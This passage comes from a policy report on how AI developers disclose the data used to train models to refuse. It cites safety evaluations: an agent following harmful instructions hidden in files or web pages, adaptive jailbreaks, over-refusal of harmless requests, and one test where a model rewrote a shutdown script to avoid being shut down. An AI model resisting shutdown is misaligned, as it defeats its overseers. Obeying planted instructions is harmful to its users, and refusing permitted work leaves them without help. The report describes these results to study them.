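where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is teacher $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight given to that teacher. As before, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

This leaves much about refusal open, as a simple case shows. Suppose there are only two possible answers to a harmful request, and two teachers, one that refuses 99% of the time and one that refuses 30% of the time. If the teachers' weights add up to 1, the loss is lowest when the student's log-odds of refusing are the weighted average of the teachers' log-odds. With equal weights, the student refuses 87% of the time. If the more permissive teacher has four times the weight of the other, the student refuses 56% of the time. In practice, DeepSeek aims for the student to learn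 from whichever teacher suits the task, so the result also depends on which teacher handles harmful requests. The report's account of the distillation does not identify one.

DeepSeek also used no separate reward model for tasks without a checkable answer. The model being trained graded answers itself, using written rubrics. A rubric for harmful requests would show when DeepSeek thinks a refusal deserves a high score, but the description of the grader doesn't include such a rubric.

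DeepSeek also mentions safety tuning in *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, a general explanation for users. The company says it constructs "specialized safety data to align the model with human values", but doesn't say how much data there is, what the examples contain or how it trains on them. The document is a little more specific about pretraining, where filters remove hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and text that may infringe someone's rights.

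That description would fit refusals about weapons as well as approved answers about Taiwan, so nobody could have used it to predict the political behaviour that researchers found in DeepSeek-R1. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index when R1 was new, had already objected that DeepSeek's pretraining and instruction-tuning data were closed.

### Why a policy or a score doesn't describe training

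Some developers publish a behaviour policy, which sets out how they want a model to respond and can be a useful standard for testing. Before releasing Inkling, for example, Thinking Machines Lab had Scale AI look for answers that broke its model spec. Scale AI could do this without knowing which examples had taught Inkling to refuse.

A policy describes what the developer intended, but training can produce something else. Preference training weakened refusal in OLMo 2 because a set of labels favoured answers to harmful requests. A written policy against such answers would not have revealed those labels.

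Models with the same safety score can behave very differently. The K2 team compared its largest new model with its predecessor, K2-V2, using the same prompts and judge. Higher scores in the table are better.

| Area tested | K2-V2 | K2-Horizon 375B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.967 | 0.918 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 0.911 | 0.828 |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.637 | 0.800 |

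The older model resisted attacks better but declined many more harmless requests. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the safety tuning had stayed the same.

Scores also depend on what counts as a good answer. One test used leading questions about people and institutions in the Emirates and graded the answers for neutrality. A refusal automatically passed most of the neutrality checks. K2-V2 scored 0.856 and K2-Horizon 0.818, but K2-V2 refused 29.5% of the questions and K2-Horizon refused 12%. In a related test, K2-Horizon refused 99.5% of harmful requests involving local targets such as government bodies and members of the royal family, while two models from other developers refused 96%. The test shows that the K2 team considers such requests important, but it doesn't show whether the team trained the model on similar ones.

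A model that scores well on chat safety tests may be less safe when it uses tools. The 375B model had a perfect score on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests. When the team gave it tools and asked it to carry out 194 malicious tasks, it fully refused 58% of them, and only 30% of those involving files. It did worst when the harmful instructions were hidden in a web page or file that it had to read. It fully refused one of 40 such tasks, and in 25 of them it gave substantial help or took an unsafe action.

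A model can also appear safe because it is unable to complete a harmful task. The smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, gave little or no harmful help on 90% of malicious web-browsing tasks, compared with 65% for the largest. The team suspects that the smallest model often failed to operate the browser.

In the K2 team's evaluations, all six models had the same weaknesses, including over-refusal. The largest declined about half of the prompts in two difficult sets of harmless requests. Because these weaknesses didn't shrink as the models grew, the team attributes them to the training recipe. That is reasonable, but the recipe includes pretraining as well as safety tuning. The team also says that its post-training differed more between model sizes than any other stage did, so a weakness common to all six could come from shared pretraining data as easily as from safety tuning.

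Scores can also be misleading when training data and test data overlap. Ai2 has trained models on examples from WildJailbreak, which is also a common safety test. A developer can use separate portions of a dataset for training and testing, but readers need to know whether it did.

Thinking Machines Lab's own tests of Inkling paired harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Four outside organizations also tested the model before release, and the company fine-tuned it to see how dangerous it could become. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add much risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. These tests are useful evidence about the risk of releasing Inkling, but they reveal little about which examples the company used for safety tuning.

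### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. Its 100 indicators, each worth one point, cover how a company builds a model, the model itself, and how people use it. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. For six that didn't, including Alibaba, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they collected public information themselves, using AI agents to help search. Companies could then clarify their practices and disclose more.

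| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The overall average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

The score fell from 58 to 40 partly because the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs had disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but didn't in 2025, and the researchers found similar reversals at other companies. Changes in individual companies' scores varied widely, with Amazon losing 2 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

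Scores varied widely among developers that publish weights. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models are much more widely used, averaged 30. The index did not score Ai2 or the K2 team, so it offers little evidence about fully open models.

Twenty of the indicators from 2025 concern training data. They cover where the data came from, how the company processed it, how large it is, which languages and subjects it includes, and whether outsiders can obtain it. One covers the instructions the company gave to the people who produced data. Disclosing these instructions in detail could reveal part of a safety policy, since they may explain when a refusal is the better response.

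However, the researchers' summary of these indicators doesn't list safety examples separately. Under the index, a company discloses its five main sources for each way of acquiring data, such as licensing it or generating it with a model. Safety examples are usually a small part of the total, so their sources might not be among the five. A company could therefore earn points for describing its data without saying anything about how it taught the model to refuse.

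The 2023 and 2024 editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index had indicators for risks, mitigations and policies on model behaviour. Companies are generally more forthcoming about these subjects than about data. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that most companies reported risk evaluations, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

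In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek got no point for the indicator on users' data in training. DeepSeek also had not disclosed the name of the program that collects its web text, which website owners would need to block it.

### Reasons for withholding data

Developers probably keep safety data private mainly because of competition. Good examples are expensive to make, and a rival could train on them. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an especially low score on the index but gain little from a very high one. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions about a product than individual users do.

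The ODI, a British institute that promotes open data, argued in January 2025 that without more information about the training data, nobody could confirm DeepSeek's claims about how efficiently it had developed its models. The same is true of claims about safety tuning. Withholding the data also protects it less than it seems to, since Barbero and colleagues extracted enough examples from one OLMo 2 model to train another that scored similarly on most benchmarks.

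Copyright is a stronger reason for withholding pretraining data than for withholding safety examples. Pretraining corpora contain huge amounts of other people's writing, whereas annotators and language models write many safety examples for training. Wan and colleagues note the continuing lawsuits over training data and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of one case.

Privacy matters more in post-training. DeepSeek says a small portion of its question-and-answer data may draw on what users typed, with identifying details removed. Users can opt out, but those who don't may not expect their questions to appear in a public dataset. Privacy is a good reason to withhold those examples, but it doesn't apply to synthetic ones.

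The risk of misuse is a stronger reason for secrecy, because a preference dataset may contain dangerous answers marked as rejected, and publishing them could help someone cause harm. But secrecy also hurts safety, because outsiders can't find labelling mistakes in data they can't see. Thinking Machines Lab recommends releasing powerful models in stages, with monitored access and vetted users before the weights become public. Developers could similarly give approved researchers access to their most sensitive safety data.

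None of these reasons prevents a developer from publishing basic facts about its safety data, such as the number of examples, the languages and types of harm they cover, the share that calls for refusal, and who or what wrote the answers. Such a summary would not reveal private messages or dangerous answers, and it would give competitors little to train on.

### Safeguards that stay on the server

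Even a complete account of safety tuning would not cover the filters that run on a developer's servers. People who download the weights have to add their own or do without. The K2 team, for example, advises anyone using its 0.9-billion- or 3.7-billion-parameter model in a chat service to add external safeguards.

In its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia AI, an organization that works on AI safety in China, measured how much difference additional guardrails make. It tested an August 2026 version of DeepSeek's largest V4 model with and without them. DeepSeek paid for the study but had no say in the tests or findings, and the payment did not depend on the results.

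In one test, the model could avoid being shut down by rewriting the shutdown script. It did so in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. These figures measure resistance to shutdown, so they can't be compared with the refusal rates elsewhere in this report. Concordia AI also cautions that the model often seemed to recognize this kind of test, which may have changed its behavior.

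The jailbreak results are more relevant to refusal. When attackers adapted their prompts to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. With guardrails, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but without them it broke safety rules much more often.

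Concordia AI ran all of its tests through an API, so even the results without guardrails come from a hosted model. They are probably a good guide to the downloaded version, though the two versions may not behave identically.

About a week after the assessment came out, DeepSeek published a policy on releasing its models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. Before publishing any weights, it will test the model, without external guardrails, for four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

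The rules are stricter for models that are more capable in any of these areas. If a model is weaker than the best existing open-weight model, DeepSeek can publish the weights under its standard procedure. If it matches or beats that model, an ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release. If it also reaches the level of leading closed models, DeepSeek must show that the remaining risk is well below its limits. The company relies on expert judgment rather than numerical thresholds, and hasn't promised to publish the full analysis behind such a decision.

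DeepSeek will state in future model cards which risks it evaluated and why it released the model. Users would learn more about the version they download, because the tests will no longer include protections that stay on DeepSeek's servers. As reported, though, the policy doesn't commit the company to describing the safety data it trained the model on.

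## What law and standards require developers to disclose

Laws in the European Union and California require developers to publish information about the data they use for pretraining and fine-tuning. Neither law requires a separate entry for safety examples, so a developer can usually comply without explaining how it taught a model to refuse.

### The EU's public summary of training content

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. General-purpose models include most large language models. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025.

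According to the notice that accompanies the template, the summary covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so safety examples are in scope. However, the template sorts data by source rather than purpose, with headings for public datasets, data obtained from third parties, web pages, user data, synthetic data and other sources. A developer's refusal examples could be spread over several headings, mixed with mathematics problems and ordinary conversation.

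Developers also have to say little about small datasets. They have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for that type of content, such as text. For a developer that trained on 4 trillion text tokens from public datasets, the threshold would be 120 billion tokens. At 500 tokens per example, all of WildJailbreak would come to about 131 million tokens, roughly 1/900 of that threshold.

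The heading for synthetic data is more useful because a developer that trained on text from another company's commercially available model must identify that model. Readers could then find out which model's refusals the new one learned to imitate, but not how many there were or which requests were refused.

The template's priorities fit its purpose. According to the Act's recitals, which explain the law's aims, the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. A publisher checking whether a company copied its website doesn't need to know about a few thousand refusals written by contractors.

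Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. These include Llama 3.1 and the original DeepSeek-R1, but not gpt-oss, which came out three days after the cut-off. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it didn't postpone the training summary, which is a duty for general-purpose models.

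### What only regulators and business customers see

Article 53 also requires companies to prepare technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. This documentation is much closer to what a researcher studying refusal would want. Under Annex XI of the Act, it must include the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimize, and how many training examples were used, where they came from and how they were selected.

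The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Companies whose models pose this risk must also document any adaptations, "including alignment and fine-tuning", where applicable. This is the most direct reference to safety tuning in the Act's disclosure rules.

A voluntary code of practice adds detail for companies that sign it. For each model with systemic risk, a signatory gives the AI Office a report that includes a description of how the model should behave and a list of topics on which it should refuse requests. The signatory publishes a summary of the report only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

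The AI Office must keep the technical documentation confidential. Businesses that build products on a model receive a shorter version that describes the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated it.

Many open-weight models are exempt from both sets of documentation. A model qualifies only if its developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Olmo 3 would appear to qualify. Meta's Llama 3.1 probably wouldn't, because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

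The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so for the larger Olmo 3 model it was at most about

$$6\times(32\times10^{9})\times(5.9\times10^{12})\approx1.1\times10^{24}$$

or a ninth of the threshold. Ai2 has published its data anyway. But another developer could release a model of the same size under the same licence, keep all its safety data private, and have no duty to prepare Annex XI documentation about it.

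Exempt developers still have to publish the training summary because, according to the recitals, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data used for training or fine-tuning.

### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, whether or not users pay, so it appears to cover downloadable models too. The law defines training to include testing, validation and fine-tuning by the developer.

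The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website, with at least twelve items:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a general range
- the types of data points
- whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
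- whether they contain personal information
- whether they contain aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
- when the data was collected
- when the developer first used the datasets
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The fourth item could reveal whether a developer trained on refusals, because the law defines "types of data points" in labeled datasets as the types of labels. A developer that trained on WildGuardMix and followed the law closely would list the dataset's labels for harm and refusal. Readers would learn that the training data included examples of refusal, but not which requests were refused.

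The ninth item could also help, because a developer that filtered out text about biological weapons would have to disclose the purpose of the filtering, though not how the filter worked or how much text it removed.

In practice, developers can meet the requirement for a high-level summary with very general statements. Early postings from large companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly describe broad types of sources, such as public web pages, licensed material and user data. These descriptions are too general to distinguish one company's refusal training from another's.

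xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025, arguing that the law's disclosure requirements would force it to give up trade secrets and violate its right to free speech. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. The law sets no penalty of its own, so its effect will also depend on how the state enforces it.

### The open source AI definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a definition of open source AI in October 2024. It has no legal force, but it requires more disclosure about training data than either law does.

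To meet the definition, a developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. This information includes a complete description of all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, filtered and labelled it. The developer must also list all the training data that others can download or buy, and say where to get it.

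For safety tuning, the description of labelling is the most valuable part. With OLMo 2, readers might have noticed the problem with the preference labels that weakened refusal if the description had included the fact that they rewarded lively or detailed answers, even harmful ones. The training code would add settings such as DPO's $\beta$ and the order of the training stages.

However, developers can keep data private if they can't legally share it, as long as they describe it. This was the most disputed part of the definition. OSI argues that requiring all the data would exclude systems trained on medical records, for example, and that copyright and privacy laws differ between countries. Critics, including the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, reply that training data is part of what people need to study and change a model, as source code is for a program.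 They think a system with secret data shouldn't be called open source.

The evidence on refusal partly supports each side. People can change how a model refuses without its original data, as Kim and Kim did by fine-tuning base models on their own examples. But a description of the data is a poor substitute for the data itself when researchers want to find out why a model refuses, because methods like Goodfire's need the individual examples.

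It is also unclear when two systems are "substantially equivalent". Refusals varied enough between Chang and colleagues' repeated runs that a rebuilt model could match the original in general ability but differ in some of its refusals.

### DeepSeek's release policy

Developers can also set disclosure rules for themselves. For example, DeepSeek's new policy requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. The company published a 12-page summary of the policy on 3 December 2026.

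The policy has three capability tiers, and DeepSeek assigns each model a tier for each type of risk. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that the tiers don't depend on an overall benchmark ranking. A model could therefore be average overall but strong enough at cyberattacks for DeepSeek to offer it online and withhold the weights.

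The most detailed account of what DeepSeek will publish comes from 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. Every release will have a model card, and some will also have a technical report. Together, these will cover at least:

- the model's version, architecture, size and licence
- its intended uses and known limitations
- the data used in pretraining and "optimization training", and how DeepSeek handled personal information in it
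- a statement that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, with the risks covered, a summary of the results and the reasons for release

Optimization training here means supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the description of the data should in principle cover safety tuning. But the list doesn't include a separate description of the safety examples or of the rules for when the model should refuse. DeepSeek's existing one-sentence statement that it constructs safety data might be enough to comply.

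For models in the middle tier, 程 adds that DeepSeek will favour safeguards that still work after release. This could make training more important relative to filters on the company's servers. It could also favour removing dangerous knowledge from the pretraining data, since the effect of removal lasted longer under further training than refusal did in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. If DeepSeek listed the safeguards it used in its model cards, readers would learn much more about the model's refusals than from test scores.

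The public won't see the most important evidence about the strongest models. DeepSeek must document a safety margin before it publishes a top-tier model's weights, but Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the documents as internal written records. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that manage releases, a useful check that outsiders can't verify.

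The policy's status is also uncertain. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December. The removal could mean anything from a correction to a change of plan, so DeepSeek's next model card will be better evidence of its commitments.

### Staged release at Thinking Machines Lab

DeepSeek's policy mainly concerns whether to publish a model's weights, while Thinking Machines Lab also considers when to publish them. Nobody can recall weights after release, so a powerful model might first be available through a monitored API, then for fine-tuning on the company's servers or for use by vetted security teams, and later as a download.

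At each step, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, given how dangerous the model is and how well prepared everyone else is. A model too risky to publish today could become safe enough later, for instance once defenders have used it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that each group given access to build defences also adds people who might misuse the model.

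Staged release limits research on refusal. Outsiders can count refusals through an API, and with hosted fine-tuning they can measure how further training changes those refusals. But they can't record the model's activations until they have the weights, unless the company gives them special access. Without activations, they can't use most methods for finding out how a model computes a refusal.

The stages control who can use a model and how. None of them requires the company to describe the examples used to train the model to refuse, so a company could take a model through every stage and release it for download without disclosing its safety data.

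### A model that follows every rule

Suppose a company releases an open-weight model in Europe and California under a permissive licence, and its training compute is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Its safety data consists of:

- 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak
- 40,000 refusals written by another company's commercial model
- 20,000 preference pairs based on private user conversations, of which 55% favour the answer that complies with a harmful request

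The company follows both laws exactly, meets OSI's definition and publishes the model card that DeepSeek's policy describes. The table shows what information each document would have to include.

| Fact about the safety data | EU summary | AB 2013 posting | OSI definition | DeepSeek-style model card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It includes WildJailbreak | no, too small | perhaps, as a source | yes | not necessarily |
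| Another company's model wrote the refusals | names the model, but not what it wrote | only that there is synthetic data | yes | not necessarily |
| It includes preference labels | no | yes, as a type of label | yes, with the labelling procedure | not necessarily |
| 55% of the preference pairs favour compliance | no | no | not necessarily | no |
| The text of the preference pairs | no | no | no, if the company can't share it | no |

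A staged release would not add any disclosures. The company also wouldn't have to prepare the confidential documentation, because the model qualifies for the EU's open-source exemption.

OSI's definition makes by far the largest difference and is the only one of the four that would require the company to explain how it labelled the pairs. Without it, a reader would know that the training data included synthetic text from a named model and some kind of preference labels, but might not know that any data concerned safety.

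The 55% figure could matter more than anything else in the table. In the earlier two-answer example, the same small imbalance made compliance more than four times as likely. The company could follow every rule without publishing the 55% figure or even calculating it.
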